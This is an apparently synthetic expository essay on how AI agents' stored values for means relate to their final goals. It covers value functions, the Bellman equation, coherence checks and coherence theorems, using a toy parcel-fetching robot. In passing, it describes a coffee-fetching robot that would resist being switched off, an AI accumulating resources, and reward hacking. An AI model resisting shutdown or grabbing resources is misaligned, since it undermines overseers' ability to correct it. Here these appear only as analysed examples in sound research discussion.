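# Consistency between instrumental and final values in AI agents, and whether inconsistencies can be exploited

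## Agents, goals and the value of intermediate steps

An agent's final values are the values it places on results it pursues for their own sake. Its instrumental values are the values it places on the means to those results, such as money, a key or a strong position on a chessboard. In an agent that works well, the instrumental values follow from the final ones, so a key is worth having to the extent that it helps the agent get something behind a lock. In artificial agents the two can disagree, because most of these agents store their valuations of intermediate steps separately from the goal, and a stored valuation can be out of date or badly learned. Researchers in reinforcement learning, decision theory and economics have each studied part of the problem of when the two sets of values agree and what happens to an agent when they don't.

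A final goal (often called a "terminal goal") is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is an intermediate state or resource that the agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal.

### A robot with three moves

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, describes this process as a loop. The agent is in some state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. It picks an action using its policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number, and the loop repeats. The agent's task is to find the policy that earns the most total reward on average.

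A hypothetical robot has exactly three moves, after which it is scored on what it is holding: 10 for a parcel, 4 for a tin, 0 for nothing. The parcel is in a locked room, so the robot needs all three moves, in order, to get it: get the key, enter the room, pick up the parcel. The tin is always within reach, so the robot can take it with its last move whatever its first two moves were.

The robot's final goal is a high score at the end. Getting the key and reaching the room are subgoals that score nothing themselves. In Murphy's terms, the reward is zero for the first two moves and 10, 4 or 0 for the third. Many reinforcement learning agents also discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. By Murphy's figures, a reward of 1 that comes 15 steps later counts as 0.86 with a discount factor of 0.99. The robot's task is short and its length is known, so it does not need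 discounting, and a parcel three moves away counts for the full 10.

The scores 10, 4 and 0 are utilities. A utility function represents a preference ranking with numbers, giving larger numbers to preferred outcomes. If only the ranking mattered, 3, 2 and 1 would work just as well. The gaps between the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains how to measure them with an example about holidays. Someone who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam's utility is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, Bangkok's must be 3/4.

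By the same method, a utility of 4 for the tin means that the robot is indifferent between getting the tin for certain and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of the parcel and a 60% chance of nothing. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all three utilities by four and adding one would not change any of the robot's choices.

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the standard theory of rational choice as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a sick sister, whose survival has utility 1 and whose death has utility 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. These are also the expected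 utilities of the two actions, so the decision-maker gives her the drug. The utility function covers only outcomes, so penicillin does not appear in it. Penicillin matters because of what it probably leads to. If the decision-maker came to believe that it caused pneumonia, they would lose their reason to give it, even though what they ultimately cared about had not changed.

The robot's key is like the penicillin. In the basic version of the example the lock always works, but suppose it jams half the time. A robot that gets the key then has an even chance of getting the parcel, and if the lock jams, it still has a move left to get the tin. The expected utility of going for the key is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, which is more than the 4 it would get by ignoring the key.

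### The value function

A value function gives the best final result the agent can expect from each state. The robot's value function fits in a small table.

| Situation | Moves left | Best final score still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 10 |
| Has the key | 2 | 10 |
| No key | 2 | 4 |
| In the room | 1 | 10 |
| Outside the room | 1 | 4 |
| Holding the parcel | 0 | 10 |
| Holding the tin | 0 | 4 |
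| Holding nothing | 0 | 0 |

Murphy defines a value function relative to a policy, as the total reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows that policy from then on. The table shows values for the best policy. Many learning programs instead store a related function, the Q-function, which gives a value for each action in each state.

With the table in memory, the robot does not need to plan ahead. At each move it compares the entries for the states it could reach next and goes to the state with the highest one. It gets the key because 10 is more than 4, without calculating anything about rooms or parcels.

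This also means that an error in the table can make the robot choose badly, even though its goal hasn't changed. Suppose the entry for having the key is 3 when it should be 10. At the start the robot compares 3 with 4, leaves the key where it is, and ends up with the tin. By its own scoring, it has done 6 points worse than it could have.

The robot's valuation of the key raises two questions. Can it contradict the robot's goal in a way that somebody could detect from the valuations themselves? If so, could somebody profit from the contradiction? The worst case is what economists and philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off by its own standards. It is not obvious that a single wrong valuation is enough to build one.

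A different fault, easy to confuse with this one, is that an agent's values can be consistent with each other but serve the wrong goal. If whoever set up the scoring mixed up the labels, so that the tin scores 10 and the parcel 4, the robot's table could still be free of contradictions. Checking it for consistency would then reveal no problem, even though the robot would reliably bring a tin to someone who wanted a parcel. Murphy's overview treats this under reward hacking, where an agent maximizes the reward it has but the result is not what the user wanted.

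### Why agents store valuations

The robot doesn't need a table, because it has so few plans that it could run through all of them before each move and pick the best. But with *b* options per move, there are *b*ⁿ sequences of *n* moves, so the number of plans grows exponentially with their length.

Programmers first ran into this at full scale in board games such as chess and Go, which no computer will ever search to the end from the opening position. *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers the history of game-playing programs, gives about 35 options per move in the middle of a chess game and about 80 moves per game, or roughly 10¹²³ sequences. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) puts the number of possible chess matches at about 10¹²⁰. Go, with about 200 options per move and 250 moves per game, has about 10⁵⁷⁵ sequences.

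Chess programs therefore look some moves ahead and score the unfinished position with an evaluation function, which is an older name for a value function. Claude Shannon proposed this approach in 1950, after estimating that an exhaustive search of chess would have to cover about 10¹²⁰ variations.

Good evaluations are hard to get in Go. Judging territory took far longer than adding up chess pieces, so most early Go programs considered only a few likely-looking moves, and according to *Learning to Play* they missed too many good ones. Later programs solved this by playing a position through to the end many times, with largely random moves, and averaging the results. This replaces a stored estimate with a fresh one, but it takes a lot of computation on every move.

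Storing a state's value works because many different histories lead to the same state. *Learning to Play* estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, a tiny fraction of the number of games. Once the robot has the key, how it got it doesn't matter. More generally, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains that if some state B tends to lead to C regardless of how the agent reached B, the agent can work out the step from B to C once and afterwards plan only how to get to B. Valuing B is a shortcut in the computation. The essay calls this shortcut a "leaky abstraction", a programming term, because B will sometimes not lead to C, and the agent then has to drop the stored value and work out the consequences again.

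A table with 10⁴⁷ rows is impossible, so for any large problem the agent has to use a function, typically a neural network, to estimate the values of states. Most of these estimates are extrapolations from similar states to ones the agent has never encountered, which adds another source of error. The method does not guarantee that the estimate for one state will be consistent with the estimates for the states that follow it.

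### Where the valuations come from

A planner computes its valuations from a model of the environment that specifies where each action leads and what reward follows, so it can fill in the whole table before it acts. The usual method is value iteration, in which the planner starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly recalculates each entry from the entries of the states that can follow it. Each recalculation uses the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value to the value of its best next state plus any reward on the way. For the robot, three sweeps through the table are enough.

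A reinforcement learner starts without such a model and estimates values from experience. Murphy describes the simplest version, temporal-difference learning, in which the agent moves the entry for the state it has just left toward the reward it received plus the entry for the state it has reached. Suppose the robot starts with zeros everywhere and moves each entry halfway toward its target. The first successful trip changes only the entry for being in the room, which goes from 0 to 5. On the second trip the entry for the key rises to 2.5 and the room to 7.5. After the third the key is at 5 and the room at 8.75. More trips would bring both close to 10. If training stopped here, the robot would value the key at half of what it should, purely because the parcel's reward affects the key's entry gradually, through the entry for the room.

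Learners are normally in this condition while they are still learning, and in large problems it may have no clear end. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms lack the convergence guarantees of exact planning and can settle on inferior policies without any diagnostic sign. In Rawat's simulations, exact planning generally matched or beat learning where it was feasible.

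A large language model's valuations are hard to find, because the model has no table listing what it would give for a key. Researchers mostly infer them from its choices and the prices it states. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of outcomes and required it to answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders, because the order can affect the answer, and then fitted a utility to each outcome to predict the choices as well as possible. To allow for noise, the fit gives each outcome an average utility and a spread around it. If two outcomes have close averages, the model should sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

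When a model's choices involve money, they can be used to estimate the price it puts on a feature. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models travel dilemmas and estimated from the answers how much the models were implicitly willing to pay for a feature. If a sea view raises the chance of a booking by as much as a $20 discount does, the implied price of the view is $20. *PriceBench* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate from the bookings of 28 language models. Reusens and colleagues treat their figures as descriptions of how a model trades one thing off against another, and they tested how those trade-offs shift when the prompt includes a persona or a user's past choices.

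People disagree about what such numbers measure. One view, common in economics, is that a preference is just a pattern of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgment that explains the choice. The difference hardly matters for the robot, since anyone can look up its values in the table. It matters a lot for a language model, because a fitted utility may summarize the model's answers well without corresponding to anything the model uses to produce them.

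Researchers have recently begun to look for value functions inside language models. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would go on to solve a problem. Such a prediction is a value function in the strict sense. When they switched off the top 1% of these units in one layer at a time, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Switching off the same number of units at random left accuracy at 74.6%. They describe the causal evidence as preliminary, partly because the units they picked may overlap with ones that simply have large activations. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a value estimator on similar internal signals during reinforcement learning. Both papers concern a model's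 chances of success at its current task. To find out how much a model would pay for a key or a hotel room, researchers still depend mainly on its answers.

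## What makes something valuable as a means

The instrumental value of a key, or of any other means, is the best final result an agent can expect if it has the key, minus the best it can expect if it doesn't. If *V* gives the best expected final result from a situation, then:

instrumental value of the key = *V*(situation with the key) − *V*(same situation without it)

The robot's numbers come from its value table. After its first move, it can score 10 if it has the key and only 4 if it doesn't, so the key is worth 10 − 4 = 6. After its second move, a robot that has the key but is still outside the room can no longer get the parcel, because its one remaining move would only take it through the door. Its best score is now 4 with or without the key, so the key is worth 4 − 4 = 0.

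A key that someone gave the robot at the start would also be worth nothing. With three moves left, the robot can get the key itself and still reach the parcel, so its best score is 10 either way. Fetching the key is still the right first move, because the robot chooses by comparing the states it could be in afterwards, and the best scores from those states differ by 6.

Because the difference is in the units of the final goal, it is also the most the robot should give up for the key. After the first move, a robot without the key would gain by giving up anything less than 6 points of its final score to get one. This assumes the robot will use the key well, since a robot that will take the tin regardless gains nothing from a key.

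Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a related comparison in *The Reasons that Agents Act* to decide whether an outcome was among an agent's reasons for acting. On their basic definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that other action just as good. If the robot were certain to have the key even after standing still, standing still would be as good as fetching it, so the key was the reason for fetching. If fetching the key also scratches the floor, the scratch is a side effect, because guaranteeing it would not make standing still any better. By this test, the coffee-fetching robot in their own example intends to acquire the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off before it finishes, because it could skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed.

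### How the value of a means changes

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a person who wants chocolate takes their car keys to drive to the supermarket, then learns that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. They put the keys back and order a chocolate pizza. The keys haven't changed and the person wants chocolate as much as before, but the keys are no longer useful for getting it.

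How an agent gets a means also matters. One example in the same essay is that nobody who needed to get into a car to buy chocolate would rip the door off with a steam shovel. The robot would make the same mistake if it got the key in a way that wedged the locked room shut. It would have the key, but the best score it could still get would be 4.

Instrumental value also changes with the agent's beliefs, even when its goal stays fixed. If the robot believes that the lock works with probability *p*, the key is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 4 = 6*p* after the first move. The key is worth 6 if the robot believes the lock is reliable, 3 if it believes the lock jams half the time, and 0 if it believes the lock is broken, while the scores for the parcel and tin stay the same. In the penicillin example, giving the drug is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. For someone who believed the reverse probabilities, giving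 it would be worth −0.6, but owning it would be worth at least 0, since its owner need not use it.

Two agents can therefore share a final goal and value the same key very differently without either contradicting itself, though one of them may be wrong about the lock. Likewise, a change in what an agent will pay for a key is weak evidence that its goal has changed, unless its beliefs about locks and rooms have stayed the same.

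### Why instrumental values do not add up

Suppose the robot has made its first move, has no time to get another key, and holds zero, one or two keys. Its best score depends on how the door works.

| Keys held | Either key opens the door | The door needs both keys |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| One | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If either key opens the door, the first key the robot gets is worth 6 and the second is worth nothing. If the door needs both keys, the first is worth nothing by itself and the second is worth 6. No fixed value per key fits both cases, because a key's value in each case depends on whether the robot already has the other.

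A test that considers one outcome at a time also fails for the two-lock door. If one key were guaranteed, standing still would still be worse than fetching both, so the basic test of Ward and colleagues would count neither key as intended. They deal with this by testing sets of outcomes. In their example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would make her give. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good, provided that no smaller part of the set would be enough. Both keys and all three of Alice's reasons therefore count as intended, but the charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive, does not.

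Adding up the instrumental values of the steps in a single plan also gives the wrong total. The key is worth 6 after the first move and being in the room is worth 6 after the second, which sum to 12, but the whole plan gains the robot only 6 points over taking the tin. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that a sum over instrumental values may count the same final value more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* makes the same point with a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on to Z, which is good for its own sake. Only Z contributes value to the world, so a shortcut to Z that skipped some of the earlier steps would lose no value.

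### Ends, sources of value and rational requirements

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that the contrast philosophers often draw between instrumental and intrinsic value runs together two distinctions. People value ends for their own sake and means for the sake of something else, whereas intrinsic and extrinsic goods differ in whether their value comes from the thing itself or from another source. Holding the parcel is an end for the robot, but it is worth 10 because of the scoring rule someone wrote, not because of anything about the parcel itself. It is therefore a final goal whose value is extrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, name Korsgaard among several philosophers who hold that some final values are not intrinsic.

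In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) accepts the two contrasts but amends both. First, a man may value his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, which is neither valuing it for its own sake nor valuing it for its effects. Second, a thing can have instrumental value that nobody recognizes, as penicillin did for millennia. The second point matters for artificial agents because "the best result the agent can expect" could be calculated from either the agent's own probabilities or the true ones. A robot that wrongly believes the lock is broken values the key at 0 when its true value is 6. The robot then fails to get the parcel, even though its valuation fits its beliefs.

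Langton's miser makes the opposite mistake by valuing money, which is useful, for its own sake. Training can produce a similar mistake in an artificial agent by rewarding a means as though it were the end.

Philosophers also disagree about which effects count. An aspirin may stop a pain without causing anything good, and the Encyclopedia's entry reports that some philosophers still call it instrumentally good because of what it prevents. Subtracting the value of the outcome without the aspirin from the value of the outcome with it gives the same answer. The subtraction also offsets good effects with bad ones, whereas some philosophers would prefer to call something with both kinds of effect both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad.

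How much a means is worth is a different question from whether an agent is irrational for failing to take it. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, discusses the second question. The usual rule prohibits a combination of attitudes: intending an end, believing that a certain step is necessary for it, and not intending that step. This rule doesn't measure how much a step is worth, and it covers only necessary steps. A robot that could sometimes force a door open would still gain from having a key, even though the key isn't necessary. A necessary step may also not be worth taking. Brunero takes from John Broome the case of Chris, who intends to buy a boat and believes that this requires borrowing money. If the debt would be too large to be worth it, the reasonable response is to reconsider buying the boat.

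R. Jay Wallace tried to reduce this rule to consistency of belief. He argues that people who fail to intend the necessary means believe three things that cannot all be true: that they can achieve the end, that they can achieve it only if they intend the means, and that they do not intend the means. Brunero replies with Michael Bratman's distinction between consistency and means-end coherence. Suppose Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study, but forgets to form a plan to study. She hasn't noticed the omission, so she has no belief about it, and her beliefs and intentions are consistent. She is still open to criticism because her plan lacks a necessary step. Similarly, a search for contradictions among the prices an agent states would miss a necessary step that the agent had never priced.

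### Whether instrumental goals are a different kind of goal

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that pursuing a goal as a means is different from pursuing it for its own sake. Someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake does not care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the same person is buying cocoa powder for the cake, a melted oven or broken eggs would be a serious problem. The goal of getting cocoa has unstated limits, because getting it must not make the remaining steps much harder.

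In the second example, a chef bakes a cake for the sake of a restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the limits now protect ingredients and tools for many possible dishes. Other chefs also work there, so the chef has to put the eggs back where colleagues will find them.

So far this agrees with the definition of instrumental value. A situation with cocoa and a melted oven is unlikely to lead to a cake, so its value is low. An agent that compares whole situations will respect the limits without an extra rule.

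Clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every dish, so a chef who leaves them available will mostly stay out of other people's way, whatever those people are trying to do. Wentworth and Lorell then go much further and propose an AI whose goals are all of this kind, with no final goal. They expect it to be corrigible, which in AI safety means roughly that it accepts correction from its overseers and doesn't work against them.

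Critics have objected that the chefs already share a goal. Agents who know they want the same result have reason to cooperate and keep each other informed, whether or not that result is a means to something else. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef who cares only about the restaurant might harm a taxi driver in another city, and they rely on the resources that everyone needs to extend the protection to people outside the restaurant. But a kitchen that suits every possible chef can still be deadly for cockroaches. Even inside the restaurant, good instrumental goals don't always leave room for others. A head chef may be right to close the restaurant for renovation, even though this blocks every other chef's work for weeks.

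A further objection is that an AI with no final goal might fill the world with batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. A defender can reply that it would do so only where this didn't hinder other projects, and would let those projects use the equipment. This reply doesn't specify how much hindrance is too much. In the cake example, a broken egg matters exactly as much as it lowers the chance of a cake. Without the cake or some substitute for it, there is no way to calculate how much a hindrance matters. Wentworth and Lorell list the exact form of the limits as an open problem and report no experiments, so the first half of their argument is much better supported than the second.

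### Money, information and open options

Suppose the robot has to buy its key for five coins. With four coins or fewer its best score is 4, and with five or more it is 10, so the fifth coin is worth 6 and every other coin is worth nothing. The value of real money rises more smoothly with the amount held because money buys many things at many prices, but that value still comes from what the holder can do with it and disappears if there is nothing left to buy.

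*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) applies the same with-and-without comparison to information. A fact has value if an agent can attain higher utility by observing it before deciding than by deciding without it. Suppose there is an even chance that the lock will jam, and the robot could learn at the start whether it will. In the ordinary version, this information is worth nothing, because an uninformed robot can try the lock and still take the tin, so it averages 7 either way.

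If a jammed lock also traps the robot, it ends with 0. Trying the lock without knowing whether it is jammed then gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is still better than going for the tin. A robot that knew in advance would average 7, so the information is worth 2. This gain comes entirely from the cases where the lock is jammed and the robot goes for the tin instead, because learning that the lock works would not change what it does.

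Everitt and colleagues also ask when an agent has an incentive to influence something as a means. In their diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. Such an incentive is possible when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the thing in question to the agent's utility. For example, a system that recommends posts to earn clicks could have an incentive to influence its users' opinions if the posts can change those opinions and the opinions affect what users click on. Ward and colleagues proved that the same graphical condition applies to their notion of intention. The diagrams show where such an incentive could arise, but its size depends on the probabilities and utilities involved.

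Keeping options open has value when the agent will learn something before it has to choose. Suppose it is equally likely that the parcel scores 10 and the tin 4, or the other way round, and the robot finds out which just before its last move. With the key, it can be in the room by then and take whichever object scores 10. Without the key, it can only take the tin, which averages 7. The key is therefore worth 3, even though the robot will leave the parcel half the time. If the robot found out only after its last move, the key would be worth nothing, because either object would average 7.

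Neither a person deciding whether to spend $20 nor an artificial agent with limited computing power can work out everything the money might buy later. Both can use a rough estimate of money's value and treat money as good to have. This is reasonable as long as they keep treating that value as an estimate, which can be wrong in a way that the robot's score for the parcel cannot. Suppose the robot spreads the key's 6 points evenly over five coins, at 1.2 each. On its last move, it finds four coins on the floor and values them at 4.8. It picks them up, leaves the tin behind and scores 0.

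## When stored valuations agree with a final goal

The robot that left a tin behind for four useless coins had stored a wrong valuation. Someone could find such errors by working through every possible plan and comparing the results with the stored values, but agents store values to avoid that work. It takes much less computation to compare each stored value with the values of the situations one move away.

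Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, introduces the idea with the Fibonacci numbers. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A simple program that applies this rule recalculates the same numbers many times, so its running time grows exponentially with the position of the number it has to find. If the program stores each number it calculates, in what programmers call a cache, its running time grows only in proportion to that position.

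Suppose an 11 overwrites the 8. The table now has 3, 5 and 11 in a row. Since 3 + 5 is 8, these three numbers are enough to show that at least one of them is wrong. The next two sums also fail, because 5 + 11 is not 13 and 11 + 13 is not 21. The 11 is the only number in all three failed sums, so it is the most likely error.

Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every small group of entries is consistent in this way. For a table of values, the condition is the Bellman equation, which a planner also uses to calculate the entries.

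### The consistency condition

Wentworth's main example is a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player chooses one of four operations: double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or halve it if it is even and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The number stays the same if the operation doesn't apply or would take it out of range. The score depends only on the final number, and each number can be worth any amount.

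From 23, the player can move to 25, 22 or 70, or stay at 23 by trying to double it. The value of 23 with five turns left must therefore equal the highest value among 23, 25, 22 and 70 with four turns left. There are more than a million sequences of ten operations from any starting number, but 1,000 such checks cover the whole table, and each involves at most five entries.

Written out in full, the Bellman equation is:

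*V*(situation) = the highest available value of [reward for the move + *V*(next situation)]

If a move can have several results, *V*(next situation) is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. At the end there is no next situation, so *V* is the final score. In the number game and in the robot's task, all rewards before the end are zero.

The robot can use this equation to fill in its table backwards. Each row below needs only the values in the rows above it.

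| Situation | Moves left | Values of the next situations | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the parcel / the tin / nothing | 0 | none | 10 / 4 / 0 |
| In the room | 1 | parcel 10, tin 4, nothing 0 | 10 |
| Outside the room | 1 | tin 4, nothing 0 | 4 |
| Has the key | 2 | in the room 10, outside 4 | 10 |
| No key | 2 | outside 4 | 4 |
| Start | 3 | has the key 10, no key 4 | 10 |

Now suppose the entry for having the key changes to 3. Its best next situation is still worth 10, so the entry breaks the consistency condition. This mismatch is called a local gap, and its size here is 3 − 10 = −7. The starting entry has a gap too, because it is still 10 while the better of its two next entries is now 4. Someone who checks the table backwards from the end will reach the key's entry before the starting entry. All the later entries will have passed the check, so if the final scores are right, the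 key's entry must be wrong.

If the robot then recalculated its starting entry from the damaged one, it would store 4 for the start. That entry would also be wrong, since the robot can still get 10, but it would agree with its neighbours. The only remaining gap would be at the key, so one gap can cause several wrong entries. A gap can also be harmless: if the entry for having no key rose from 4 to 5, it would break the condition, but the robot would still fetch the key because 10 is greater than 5.

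Wentworth expects errors like these to be common in learned values, including people's. People learn valuations from experience, but they also take them directly from others. For example, someone who hears that broccoli is healthy starts to value it more. An idea that includes the claim that spreading it is very important can spread this way, whether or not it helps anyone get what they ultimately want.

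### Why local checks are enough

A table with no local gaps is correct throughout if its final entries are correct. The proof uses backward induction, starting at the end of the task and working back one move at a time.

With no moves left, each entry is a final score, so it is correct by assumption. Now suppose that every entry with *n* moves left is correct, and take any situation with *n* + 1 moves left. After one move, *n* moves remain, so the entry for the new situation is the best score still possible. The best score over all plans is therefore the highest entry among the situations the agent can reach in one move. The stored value equals this number because there is no local gap, so every entry with *n* + 1 moves left is also correct. The same argument works for *n* + 2 and so on, back to the start.

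An agent with such a table gets the best possible result by always moving to the next situation with the highest entry. Along the robot's best route, all four entries are 10, and the last one is its score. The proof also gives a way to trace errors, because if an entry is wrong, either some final entry is wrong or there is a gap somewhere between that entry and the end.

Wentworth's post doesn't cover approximate consistency, but a bound is easy to derive. If the final entries are correct and no gap is larger than ε, entries with one move left are off by at most ε, entries with two moves left by at most 2ε, and so on, because taking the highest of several numbers never magnifies the errors in them. An agent with *n* moves that follows the highest entries can lose at most 2*n*ε, because its starting entry may be too low by *n*ε and its actual score may fall short of that entry by another *n*ε.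 If the robot's gaps are at most 0.5, it can lose at most 3 points. The next-best result is 6 points worse than the parcel, so the robot will still get the parcel.

The proof requires the task to end. Suppose two rooms lead to each other and to an exit that scores 10, with no limit on moves. If the table gives each room a value of 50, both entries pass the check, because each room's best next situation is the other room. An agent with this table would walk back and forth forever and never collect the 10. Discounting solves this. With a discount factor of 0.99, each room can be worth at most 0.99 times the other unless the exit is better, so two entries of 50 fail.

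### Consistent values for the wrong goal

A robot with the scores swapped, 10 for the tin and 4 for the parcel, can fill in its table the same way, by working backwards. The table below compares the result with the correct table and with the one that has the wrong entry for the key.

| Situation | Correct table | Wrong entry for the key | Swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
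| Has the key | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| No key | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| In the room | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outside the room | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Holding the parcel | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Holding the tin | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Holding nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local gaps | none | at the start and the key | none |
| What the robot brings | parcel | tin | tin |

Both faulty robots bring a tin, but only the one with the wrong entry for the key has inconsistent values and does worse than it could by its own final scores. The robot with swapped scores gets the highest score it can. It gives the key a value of zero, which is the right instrumental value for a robot that wants a tin. To find its mistake, someone would have to compare its final scores with what the user wanted.

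A table of Fibonacci numbers can go wrong in the same way. If its first two entries are 2 and 1, the addition rule produces 3, 4, 7, 11 and 18. Every sum is correct, but the result isn't the Fibonacci sequence.

Wentworth explains that the goal directly determines only the final entries in the table. Each of the other entries must equal the best of the entries the robot can reach from it, and the environment allows the same moves whether the robot wants parcels or tins. A researcher can therefore check a trained system's values for contradictions without knowing its goal.

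Wentworth then goes too far by drawing the stronger conclusion that a system acting on values with gaps in them does not maximize any utility function over final states. The robot with a 5 where its table should have a 4 has a gap, but it still gets the parcel every time. A gap shows that the table is wrong somewhere, and the error harms the robot's behaviour only if it changes a choice.

The researcher also has to know how the environment works, or how the agent believes it works. An entry of 7 for having the key leaves a gap if the lock is reliable, but it is correct for a robot that believes the lock jams half the time. No belief about the lock could make an entry of 3 correct, because even a robot that believes the lock is broken can still take the tin, so its entry should be 4.

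### Behaviour that fits no final goal

When an agent has no table of stored valuations to check, as with most language models, researchers can still ask whether any consistent set of values could explain its choices. Wentworth gives the example of a system that always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If each trade reflects a strict preference, no consistent values fit, because the cookie would have to be worth more than itself. If the system might also trade between foods it values equally, all three must be worth the same to it.

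Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, extend this reasoning to policies in general. In their setting, each move has one certain result, the agent can see the whole state, and only the final state has value. A policy is optimal for a set of final values if no other policy reaches a better final state. If all final states are worth the same, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case.

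In their simplest example, the agent can get from any state to any other in one move, and its policy is to always stay put. For instance, a robot at a shelf could swap what it is holding for any other object at every move, but never does. If it starts with a parcel, it keeps it even though it could take a tin. If that is optimal, the parcel must be worth at least as much as the tin. But the robot also keeps the tin if it starts with that, so the tin must be worth at least as much as the parcel. The same holds for every pair of objects, so the policy is optimal only if all the objects are worth the same.

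To prove this in general, assume that a policy is optimal for some final values, and calculate the value of every earlier state backwards from them. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value. Suppose that two states both offer a choice between X and Y as the next state, and that the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. Then X must be worth at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as X, so they are equal. The value of X is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from X, and likewise for Y, so those two final states must also be worth the same.

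Each such pair of choices implies that two final states have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, then all of them must have the same value, and the policy is optimal only if no final state is better than another. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups, with equal values within each group. The policy's remaining choices may favour one group over another, but these preferences cannot form a cycle, because groups in a cycle would have equal value and would already have been merged. The groups can therefore be ranked, and the policy is optimal for final values that follow this ranking.

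The parcel robot shows why the chain has to include every final state. Suppose it takes the tin when it is outside the room, but takes nothing when it is inside with both the parcel and the tin within reach. Ending with the tin and ending with nothing must then have equal value. Ending with the parcel can still be worth less than either, so the policy could be optimal for a robot whose only goal is to avoid parcels.

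The theorem involves no trades and no adversary. A commenter on the post objected that it skips the step where similar theorems use them. Those theorems usually start from a set of preferences and prove that a utility function can represent them, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start from values over final states and ask which policies suit those values. The objection is a fair description of what they proved. Their theorem separates policies that could serve some final goal from those that couldn't, and it gives no reason to expect training to produce one kind or the other.

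Wentworth and Lorell also list limits of their theorem. Moves with random results are easy to add, but the proof fails if part of the state is hidden from the agent. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in can't look up that state's value, and it may have reason to, for example, leave itself a note for later. The agent in the theorem also has no memory apart from the state. A robot that remembers hearing the lock jam yesterday may skip the key today, and an observer who leaves this memory out of the state will see the robot make different choices in what looks like the same situation.

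### Environments where every policy passes

The proof depends on different routes leading to the same state. Another commenter illustrated this with a building that has two doors and two prize rooms, A and B, both reachable from either door. A policy that goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door is inconsistent unless the rooms are worth the same. But if each state includes a record of the route, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states. They can have different values, so the same policy can be optimal.

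Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments that the theorem is trivial when the environment is a tree, meaning that the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes ever meet. Only one route leads to each final state, so any behaviour is optimal for the goal of reaching the final state it leads to.

If each state is the entire text so far, the states a language model can reach form a tree. Two different texts of the same length can never become identical as more text is added, so branches never rejoin. Every language model therefore passes the test, as a commenter on Wentworth's earlier post noted with some dissatisfaction.

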